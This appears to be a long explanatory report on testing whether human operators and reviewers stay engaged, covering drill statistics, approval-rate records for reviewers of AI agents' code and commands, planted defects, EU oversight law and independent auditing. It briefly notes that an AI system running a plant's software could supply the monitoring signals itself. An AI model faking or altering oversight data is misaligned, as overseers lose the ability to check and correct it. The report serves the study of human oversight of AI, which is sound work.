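| Drills passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bringing the limit down to 5 percent therefore takes 59 drills without a failure. At one drill a month, that would take almost five years, by which time the operator's skills and the plant may have changed. A single failure raises the requirement to 93 drills.

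A weak operator can also pass a short series of drills by chance. Someone who fails one drill in five on average has a 51 percent chance of passing three in a row and an 11 percent chance of passing ten.

An employer can reach 59 passed drills much sooner by combining the results of many operators, but the limit then applies to the group's average failure rate. If 59 operators each pass one drill, that average is probably below 5 percent, but one of them may still fail half the time and have passed her only drill by chance.

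Exact times provide more information than passes and fails. Suppose an operator takes 340 seconds on average to get the standby pump to full flow, with a standard deviation of 50 seconds. If her times follow a bell curve, she will miss the 420-second deadline in about 5.5 percent of drills. Response times usually have a longer tail on the slow side, and a curve with that shape raises the estimate to about 6.5 percent. Both estimates are rough, because an examiner can't determine the average and standard deviation precisely from a few drills.

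The calculation also leaves out drills in which the operator never responds, because these have no response time to record. The examiner should count these drills separately, since 13 of the 96 drivers in the NHTSA study had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in. The limits in the table also apply only to failures like the ones in the drills. If the operator knew that each drill was coming, even 59 passes would be weak evidence of how often she would miss an unexpected failure.

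## Judging people who review the work of AI systems

Many operators now supervise an AI system by approving or rejecting its output. For example, an engineer reads code an AI agent wrote, or a hiring manager confirms the software's ranking of applicants. This work leaves records without any extra equipment, so an examiner can look up how often a reviewer approved or overrode the system's output, how long she took, which tests she ran and what she edited.

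These records describe actions, and a reviewer can take the same action with or without careful thought. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another with a click because an automated score was low. A log of clicks would not show which decision the manager had considered carefully.

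### What approval and override rates can show

Suppose an AI agent writes changes to the chemical plant's control software, and an engineer must approve each change before it takes effect. Of 1,000 changes, 50 contain a fault. The table compares three engineers.

| Engineer | Faulty changes rejected (of 50) | Sound changes rejected (of 950) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every change | 45 | 5 | 95% |
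| Rejects one in 20 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two engineers can have identical approval and override rates even if one reads every change and catches 90 percent of the faults while the other rejects changes at random and catches about 5 percent. A very low override rate is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be a good system or an absent reviewer. If only two in 1,000 of an agent's changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8 percent of all changes and an absent one will approve 100 percent.

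*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the system's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing. This comparison can identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who rejects changes at random. It also requires many decisions, because if 1 percent of changes are faulty, a batch of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no faults. Someone other than the reviewer has to measure the error rate, because otherwise any faults the reviewer missed would count as correct output.

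### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. But most commands are harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with, so the 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

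Anthropic got stronger evidence from a planted test case. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been faster clickers.

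Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Testers refused only six that the checker let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 percent.

The company published these results to justify making the checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that people did poorly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, although they did not know what was being evaluated.

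With the checker on, the agent asks a person mainly when the checker has blocked something and the agent can't find another way. The remaining requests are fewer and more suspicious, so an examiner should not compare a reviewer's approval rates from before and after the checker was turned on.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code and 67 percent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent can read a password file without leaving a trace in the code it writes, so an examiner has to assess how well a person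 reviews actions separately from how well they review code.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none). Heavier use does not seem to explain this, because the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. A training certificate showing that a reviewer is aware of the risks is therefore poor evidence that she checks for them. These findings rely on volunteers' own reports. Only 20 percent of the volunteers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so an examiner may find no record to inspect.

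Reviewers can approve requests frequently for reasons other than trust or laziness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests fatigue and delivery pressure as causes. The request may also contain too little information for the reviewer to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine although the script could contain anything. Before judging the reviewer, an examiner should check whether an attentive expert could have told from the same screen that the request was dangerous.

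### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

Trends in a reviewer's record can be more informative than a single rate. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to public software projects over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews (11,429 reviews in all), the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

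Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that approval rose because the agents got better rather than because reviewers became less careful. But approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and approval of human-written contributions to the same projects fell over the same months. Both findings count against a general improvement in the code or a general softening of standards, though a reviewer might also learn with experience to give an agent better-defined work.

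They regard the drop in comments as a sign of reduced effort, because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reason could approve more code while still inspecting it as closely. But comments mostly record objections, so if the code had improved, a reviewer who read every line would also have commented less.

The time from submission to review can also be misleading as a measure of engagement. The median grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers seemed to be inspecting less. Nearly all of those hours were presumably waiting time. The log recorded when a contribution arrived and when the review came back, but not when a reviewer opened the contribution.

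Even an accurate viewing time works better as a minimum than as a score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a competent reviewer needs a minute per item, a record of 15-second approvals is good evidence that nobody reviewed the items properly, though the fault may lie with whoever set the workload. A record of two minutes per item is much weaker evidence that someone did review them properly, because the reviewer may have spent part of that time on something else.

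### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Few studies have taken several of these measures from the same people and compared them with the problems those people caught. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did so with 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate.

Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant had to hand over a working version. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another, and an obvious defect in the third. Automatic checks caught the obvious defects, which a comment also pointed out, but missed the hidden ones. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Their code had to pass the automatic checks before they could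 move on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table compares the tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect with those in which they didn't.

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
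|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Pauses of the eyes per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants' confidence hardly differed between tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and tasks where they missed it. Self-rated thoroughness was more useful, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings on different tasks. The 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves low ones. Participants also rated themselves after the task, so success may have raised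 their ratings.

Smart glasses recorded the participants' gaze. Across all tasks, their eyes paused less often when they fixed the defect. But among the 16 who had one success and one failure, their eyes paused about seven more times per minute in the successful task. The association became uncertain once the researchers allowed for time on task, so an examiner could not set a threshold that would work for any one person. These measures describe eye movement in general, and a score for looking at the faulty line itself might do better.

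Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably distinguish the successes from the failures, or the tasks with defects from those without. They mostly showed participants relaxing as the session went on. Averaging the measures over a whole task could have hidden a brief reaction, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an employer who appoints reviewers because they use agents every day may not get better reviewers.

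### Where the checking broke down

The researchers also traced what participants did in each task with a hidden defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The table shows how the 71 attempts ended.

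| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a check aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
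| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

Participants did more than the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 attempts (92 percent), but fewer than half of those 65 succeeded. An examiner who only counted tests would have given credit for nearly every attempt and missed the participants' improvement. The share of defects fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, while the share of attempts with extra checks stayed at about 92 percent. Participants saw their first-round results before the second round, and one reported suspecting a trap as a result. Participants seem to have chosen better tests in the second round and interpreted them better, but an examiner can find this out only by reading the tests.

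Counting edits has a similar weakness. The log records an edit when a reviewer renames a variable, but not when a reviewer reads a correct function closely and leaves it unchanged. An edit is good evidence of understanding only if it removes a real fault.

### Whether taking longer finds more defects

Time on task separated the successes from the failures more clearly than any other measure, except perhaps time without typing. But finding a defect creates work, so the longer times may be a result of finding defects rather than the reason people found them. The difference therefore doesn't show that employers should require a minimum time. Suppose two engineers each inspect a change for five minutes. One sees the fault and spends another five minutes asking the agent to repair it, reading the new version and testing it. The other sees nothing and approves the change. The log shows ten minutes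 for the first engineer and five for the second, although they spent the same time inspecting the original change.

The share of time without typing has the same problem. Multiplying the averages gives about 6.7 minutes without typing in the successful tasks and 2.5 in the others, so most of the extra five minutes was not spent typing. People may have been reading and thinking, as the researchers suggest, but for some of that time they may have been waiting for the agent to finish a repair. The researchers adjusted the relation between time and success for round and task order, but this cannot show whether the extra time came before or after the discovery.

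Differences between tasks also count against a simple rule, because a minimum time that suits one kind of change may be meaningless for another. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task, the quickest of the six, and 9 of 12 fixed its defect. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, and 1 of 12 fixed that defect.

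A better test would measure the time until the reviewer first reports a problem. An examiner could also measure how long each reviewer spends on changes without defects, which need no repairs, and check whether reviewers who spend longer on them catch more defects elsewhere. If they do, the extra time is probably helping. Neither measurement would stay reliable for long as a target, because reviewers could leave a review window open without reading.

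### Attention after a visible failure

An obvious failure might make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit a brief increase in caution that ends after one task with correct code.

The samples are very small. The 24 attempts came from 12 people and the 11 from six, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it only suggestive. They also report that participants fixed 40 percent of the 35 hidden defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer significant in a simple test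 of the counts.

Participants did about as well on hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round (39 percent), so there is little sign that the failure helped overall. The 1 in 11 figure is striking, but a sample of six people is too small to establish it. An examiner who plants defects should still note what came just before each one, since a reviewer whose agent has just crashed may look more vigilant than she usually is.

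### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use their results to separate three things that people call oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully the reviewer thinks she evaluated the work. The study measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what she visibly did to check it, such as reading code, going back to the requirements or running tests.
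- Effective oversight is whether she found the defect and dealt with it.

Perceived and behavioural oversight are proxies. Effective oversight is closer to what a safety rule is meant to achieve, but the study measured it by whether the participant fixed the defect. It therefore counted four attempts as failures even though the participant had recognised the problem. Those four would have been successes at a plant where the reviewer only has to reject a faulty change and send it back. The examiner should define success by the reviewer's actual duties.

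*Keeping an Eye on AI*, an interdisciplinary framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), defines effective oversight more broadly, as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. A person can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. The half a percentage point that human testers added to Anthropic's checker is a small gain by that last standard.

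In the framework, monitoring requires that the reviewer has the right information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that she can act and that an effective action is available. These distinctions help explain the failures in the programming experiment. Participants who ran only general checks never obtained the evidence they needed. In five attempts, participants obtained the evidence but did not interpret it correctly, and in four they failed at intervention. A single score would not distinguish these failures, which call for better test tools, practice in reading results, and training in repair, respectively.

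A reviewer who approves a change that disables an alarm does not make up for that harm by fixing many trivial defects. Reviewers can also do harm by "correcting" code that was right. An examiner should therefore weight defects by their consequences and include correct work in the test. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that methods for evaluating oversight in practice still need to be established.

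### Proposals for auditing reviewers

Several recent proposals go beyond counting approvals. The most direct is to plant defects in the AI system's output, as airports plant images of weapons in luggage X-rays. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and timing each step from the agent's action to the flag, the review and the repair. According to the paper, less than 0.01 percent of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At that rate, even a perfect reviewer would miss almost all flaws unless the monitors sent her the flawed cases.

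A high combined score can hide a disengaged reviewer. If Anthropic's checker and testers had formed one system, it would have scored almost 90 percent even though the people in it caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Some seeded flaws should therefore bypass the monitors and go straight to the reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests regularly measuring how many the reviewer catches unaided and running timed exercises in halting the system. The paper reports no experiment, so its indicators are proposals to try out.

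Like other planted test cases, seeded defects should look real, and there should be enough of them to judge one person. Success in the programming experiment ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so the scores of reviewers who receive different defects can't be compared directly. Somebody must also be able to remove every defect the reviewer approves before it takes effect.

Another proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI system's, because people tend to adopt an answer once they have seen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and it did not make their decisions more accurate. Recording the reviewer's first judgement also gives the examiner something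 to compare with her final decision. If she always abandons her own view when the system disagrees, her approval adds little. The method suits a diagnosis or a grade better than a thousand lines of code, which a reviewer can't judge without seeing them.

Yu and colleagues suggest an audit when one reviewer gives a long run of approvals. A run is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If 95 percent of an agent's changes are sound, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 36 percent chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

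Auditors can also judge a review by the defects found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI output, how far AI systems helped with that review, which defects the output had and when somebody found them. If most of the serious defects are found only after approval, the review is weak. The record omits defects that nobody finds, so a poor reviewer of obscure code can look good.

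A reviewer can easily satisfy most of these measures without being engaged. She can reject a few harmless changes, rerun the supplied example and wait two minutes before clicking. She can also ask another AI system to find the defects and write her reasons, which may catch planted faults without her reading any of the code. That may be a sensible way to check code, but the result measures the other system's performance. To assess the reviewer, an examiner has to watch at least some reviews she does without that help and ask her to explain a decision.

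### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. It does not impose this on every AI agent. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the relevant text, Article 14. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

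- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, for example with a stop button

These abilities overlap with four conditions for an effective overseer that Faas and colleagues take from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): the power to change what happens, enough knowledge, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. That paper links the ability to override or stop the system to power and self-control. An inspector can check a stop button in a minute, but it is much harder to establish whether a tired employee with a long queue would press it.

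Article 14 covers what a system's design must enable people to do. It sets no hit rate, maximum time to intervene or schedule for testing reviewers, and gives no method for measuring whether they are aware of their own over-reliance. Its only numerical requirement applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as law enforcement.

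Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to record, for example, whether the reviewer has had training, has been told about over-reliance, and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could tick every box while its reviewers approved everything. Alternatively, the auditor could watch reviewers at work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty output and override it correctly. This provides much better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after the software or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when the checklist results are unclear. Clear results can also be wrong, so it would be safer to test at least a sample of reviewers in every case.

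Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to allow technical standards to be ready first. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a firm could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

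## Combining the measures into a verdict that is hard to fake

Without a legal standard for testing, an employer can choose whichever measure its operators pass most easily. An inspector therefore needs to know how the measures compare and what several of them show when combined. This table lists the measures in order, from the easiest for an operator who isn't engaged to pass to the hardest.

| Measure | What it shows directly | Link to performance in a failure | How easily a disengaged operator can pass | Cost |
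|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence signal | Someone, or something, is at the controls | Very weak | Very easily | Very low |
| Self-rating | How well informed she feels | Weak | Very easily | Very low |
| Timed prompt | She can detect a signal and respond | Weak, though repeated silence suggests sleep or incapacity | Easily, even by habit | Low, but it interrupts |
| Record of approvals and viewing times | What she clicked and when | Weak, unless someone also counts the faults she let through | Easily | Low |
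| Gaze | Where her eyes point | Moderate over a long session, weak for one event | Fairly easily | Moderate |
| Heart and brain signals | Arousal or mental effort | Uncertain | Hard to do on purpose, easy by accident | High |
| Live probe | Whether she can find an answer, and how fast | Modest (correlation of about 0.3) | With some preparation | Moderate, and it distracts |
| Freeze probe | What she knows and expects at that moment | Modest (correlation of about 0.3) | With difficulty | High, as it needs a simulator |
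| Planted test case | Whether she notices a fault unprompted | Modest (about 0.2 for airport screeners) | With difficulty, if the cases look real | Moderate, but one person needs many |
| Unannounced drill | Whether she notices, decides and acts in time | Untested against real emergencies, but the task is nearly the same | With great difficulty | High |

Presence signals rank lowest because equipment can produce them without a person, as the horn circuit did at Hoxie. Self-ratings are no better, since an operator who has missed a fault feels well informed. A timed prompt requires a person to respond, but the driver at Seddon answered every prompt without knowing where he was. Similarly, a code reviewer can leave the same record of approvals whether or not she read the code.

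Looking in the right places for hours without following the work is somewhat harder, but 21 of 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle while looking at it. Few people can control their brain rhythms at will, but an operator worrying about something else may produce the same signals as one concentrating on the plant.

Probes are harder to fake because the answers depend on the state of the plant. A planted case is harder still because nobody tells the operator that there is anything to notice, and a drill also requires her to act. This order assumes that the examiner runs each test well. A drill that everyone knows about in advance, or a set of planted faults that operators have memorised, is easier to fake and belongs several rows higher up the table.

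A behavior that is a poor measure of attention, such as keeping a hand on the wheel, can still be useful to require. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers supervised an automated car while doing a memory task on a laptop. When a fallen tree appeared, 10 of the 13 drivers with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 who had to keep a hand on it. Both groups were visually distracted for about three-quarters of the drive, so a wheel sensor would not have shown who was watching the road. The test-track experiments found no benefit from holding the wheel, so the benefit may depend on the kind of failure.

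### What makes a measure hard to fake

The ranking follows the general rule that a measure resists gaming to the extent that passing it requires the same knowledge and action as the real task, at a time the operator cannot predict. The easiest way to pass such a test is to do the job, and the operator has to do it all the time because the test can come at any moment.

A test must be unpredictable and must also require the operator to know the plant and act correctly. An operator can respond to a light that comes on at random without knowing anything about the plant. If a cooling failure is announced a week ahead, the operator needs the right knowledge and action only on that day.

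An examiner can apply the rule to any proposed measure by asking who or what could pass it and still fail to stop an accident. If a drowsy person could pass, the measure needs to include a question about the plant. If a colleague or software could pass in the operator's place, someone has to confirm who is answering.

### Why most alarms can be false

Operators can easily produce the right continuous signals without being engaged, so these signals don't prove engagement, but they can show when to check on someone. Their usefulness for this depends on how often operators are disengaged.

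Suppose operators are disengaged 5 percent of the time, and a sensor catches 90 percent of lapses with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. In 10,000 readings, an operator is disengaged in 500, and the sensor raises an alarm for 450 of them. It also raises an alarm for 950 of the 9,500 readings in which she is engaged. Only 450 of the 1,400 alarms are true, or about 32 percent. As a formula:

share of alarms that are true = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

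Here h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of time that operators are disengaged. If they were disengaged only 1 percent of the time, about 8 percent of the alarms would be true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms.

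Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more lapses. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are true from 32 to 83 percent, whereas catching every lapse would raise it only to 34 percent. The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, because the operator is engaged 99.4 percent of the time when the sensor raises none, provided that nobody is gaming it.

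False alarms also affect whoever has to respond to them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. They left far fewer unanswered when they could check each alarm against other information, even if checking took more effort. Having more to do at once affected this result. A shift manager who receives alarms about an operator therefore needs a quick way to check them, such as a phone call.

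### Adding a second measure

A second sensor can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The figures in the table apply if each sensor alone catches 90 percent of lapses and has a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share true | Lapses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 450 | 950 | 32% | 50 |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 405 | 95 | 81% | 95 |
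| Both sensors, the second repeating 80% of the first's false alarms | 405 | 760 | 35% | 95 |
| Either sensor, independent errors | 495 | 1,805 | 22% | 5 |

If the two sensors make errors independently, requiring both to agree raises the share of alarms that are true from 32 to 81 percent, but nearly doubles the number of missed lapses. If they tend to be wrong at the same time, the share rises only to 35 percent and the extra misses remain, so using both sensors is worse than using one.

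Sensors often fail together. Sunlight on a camera lens, for example, degrades both the gaze score and the eyelid score taken from that camera. Measures from different equipment can also fail together, since an operator whose mind is wandering can stare at the right screen and press a button by habit. Combining a gaze score with a question about the plant works better, because little that disturbs a camera would also change what the operator knows.

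An examiner can test whether the two sensors' errors are independent by running both on people who are clearly engaged, such as operators handling a simulated fault. If each sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong at once about 1 percent of the time. In the third row of the table, both would be wrong at once 8 percent of the time.

The extra misses can be serious. Cabrall and colleagues also tested cars that took control from distracted drivers. One version took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. The second did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The second version was in control for 17 percent of the drive, compared with 56 percent for the first, and drivers were more satisfied with it. But they hit the obstacles in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 with the first version.

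Cabrall and colleagues attributed most of the collisions to technical faults, or to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't regain control. They concluded that the stricter condition had not harmed safety, but the experiment had too many technical faults to show whether it had.

### A year in one control room

Suppose the chemical plant's control room has one operator on duty at a time, and five operators share the year's 730 twelve-hour shifts, or 146 each. The table shows a possible year of testing. The margins are calculated on the assumption that operators get about 80 percent of the answers or faults right.

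| Layer | Number in a year | Per operator | What a good result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and screen activity | A reading every 5 minutes | 146 shifts | No conclusion about skill; an alarm justifies a phone call |
| Live probes at random times | 730 | 146 | The share of right answers, to within 3 points for the room and 7 for one operator |
| Planted faults on the live displays | 60, plus 60 harmless fluctuations | 12 | The room's hit rate, to within 10 points |
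| Planted faults in the simulator | 440 | 88 | With the 12 live ones, a first indication of who needs practice |
| Unannounced drills in the simulator | 20, plus 10 sessions with no failure | 4, plus 2 | If all 20 succeed, an average failure rate below 14 percent for the room |

A shift has 144 five-minute readings. One sensor with the error rates above would raise about 20 alarms per shift, 14 of them false, which is too many for a manager to follow up. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would reduce this to about seven alarms, one or two of them false. For each alarm, the manager phones the operator and asks one question about the plant. These answers don't count towards the operator's probe score, because they come from moments when she already seemed inattentive.

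With 365 random probe questions each for day and night shifts, a ten-point gap between them is unlikely to be luck. Planted faults on the live displays are a better test of whether operators notice problems, but they already outnumber the plant's real faults by about three to one, so most of the cases used to judge individuals have to be run in the simulator.

For a drill, a relief operator takes over the plant without notice, and the operator goes to the simulator. She watches a normal process there for up to two hours before anything fails, because a failure in the first few minutes would test her while she is still fresh. Being called to the simulator hints that a failure is coming, so the programme also needs planted faults at her usual desk.

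Suppose the operators answer 80 percent of the random questions correctly, catch 51 of the 60 faults and pass all 20 drills. The examiner could conclude that someone who follows the plant is usually on duty, and that operators on average correct failures like those in the drills at least 86 percent of the time. The examiner could not certify any of the five operators individually, because passing four drills out of four is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 percent. After three years without a failed drill, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 5 percent for the group but only to 22 percent for each operator.

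Existing rules require much less. American railroads must give each locomotive engineer at least one unannounced test and one observation per calendar year, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The tests must be spread over all the hours the railroad runs trains, which guards against testing only by day. But a single passed test is almost no evidence about an individual engineer. Operators of American nuclear reactors must pass an operating test every year to renew their licences, also according to eCFR.

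### Turning the results into a verdict

Each layer should have its own minimum score rather than being averaged into one, because a high gaze score should never make up for a failed drill. An operator who is present 98 percent of the time, looks at the right display 90 percent of the time, answers 85 percent of the questions and fails two of her four drills would average 81 percent. That looks respectable, although she failed half of the tests that most resemble an emergency.

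Separate minimums also make good operators more likely to fail. If each of four layers wrongly fails 5 percent of good operators, and the errors are independent, 19 percent of good operators will fail at least one. An operator who fails one layer should therefore take more tests of the same kind before the result affects her job. After even one dangerous error in a drill, however, an operator should practise that task before she works alone again.

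### Who runs the tests

An employer that saves money by keeping a nominal operator at the desk benefits from easy tests. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a similar conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Under this system, 29 percent of audit reports falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

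The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system, in which each plant had to use a randomly chosen auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

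Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Attention is also harder to recheck than pollution, because the moment has passed. But a second examiner could rescore a fifth of the drills from recordings and repeat some of the probes. A regulator could assign the examiners and pay them from a levy on all plants. A rule reproduced on FindLaw allows the regulator to run the annual test for reactor operators itself instead of accepting the plant's.

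Independent examiners also need to know the plant. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) shows how a test can leak when they don't. After a security breach at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site, inspectors prepared a written test for the guards. They asked the site's contractor to check it for accuracy, because federal officials at such sites often lacked the necessary knowledge. The contractor forwarded the test, supervisors handed it out as a training aid, and an inspector found a copy in a patrol car the night before the test. Those involved denied any intent to cheat, but the Inspector General found their denials questionable.

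The same site had a similar problem with a drill in June 2003. The drill was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes the finding that two guards saw simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly before the drill. In earlier years, guards had learned which building and wall the mock attackers would target.

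An examiner who needs technical advice should therefore get it from an expert at another plant. If someone on site has to help stage a drill safely, the examiner should name that person, give written instructions about secrecy and record who has seen the plan. The examiner should also draw the test dates at random and keep them secret from the employer.

The raw data should go to the examiner as the equipment records it. The employer can have a copy, but an employer with the only copy could delete the data from a bad night or report only averages. If an AI system runs the plant's software, the data also needs a route that the system can't alter, because the system could otherwise supply the signals itself. The examiner should list every test that was due, including those that never took place. Without that list, it is easy to overlook gaps like the missing planted-image results from some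 American airports.

Results by person and by shift can reveal problems that an average hides. If operators answer 95 percent of questions correctly by day and 65 percent at night, the plant can report 80 percent. It can also raise its average by having its best operator take most of the drills. But dividing the results too finely makes them unreliable. With five operators and two kinds of shift, each combination of operator and shift has 73 probes but only two drills.

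### Operators who intervene needlessly

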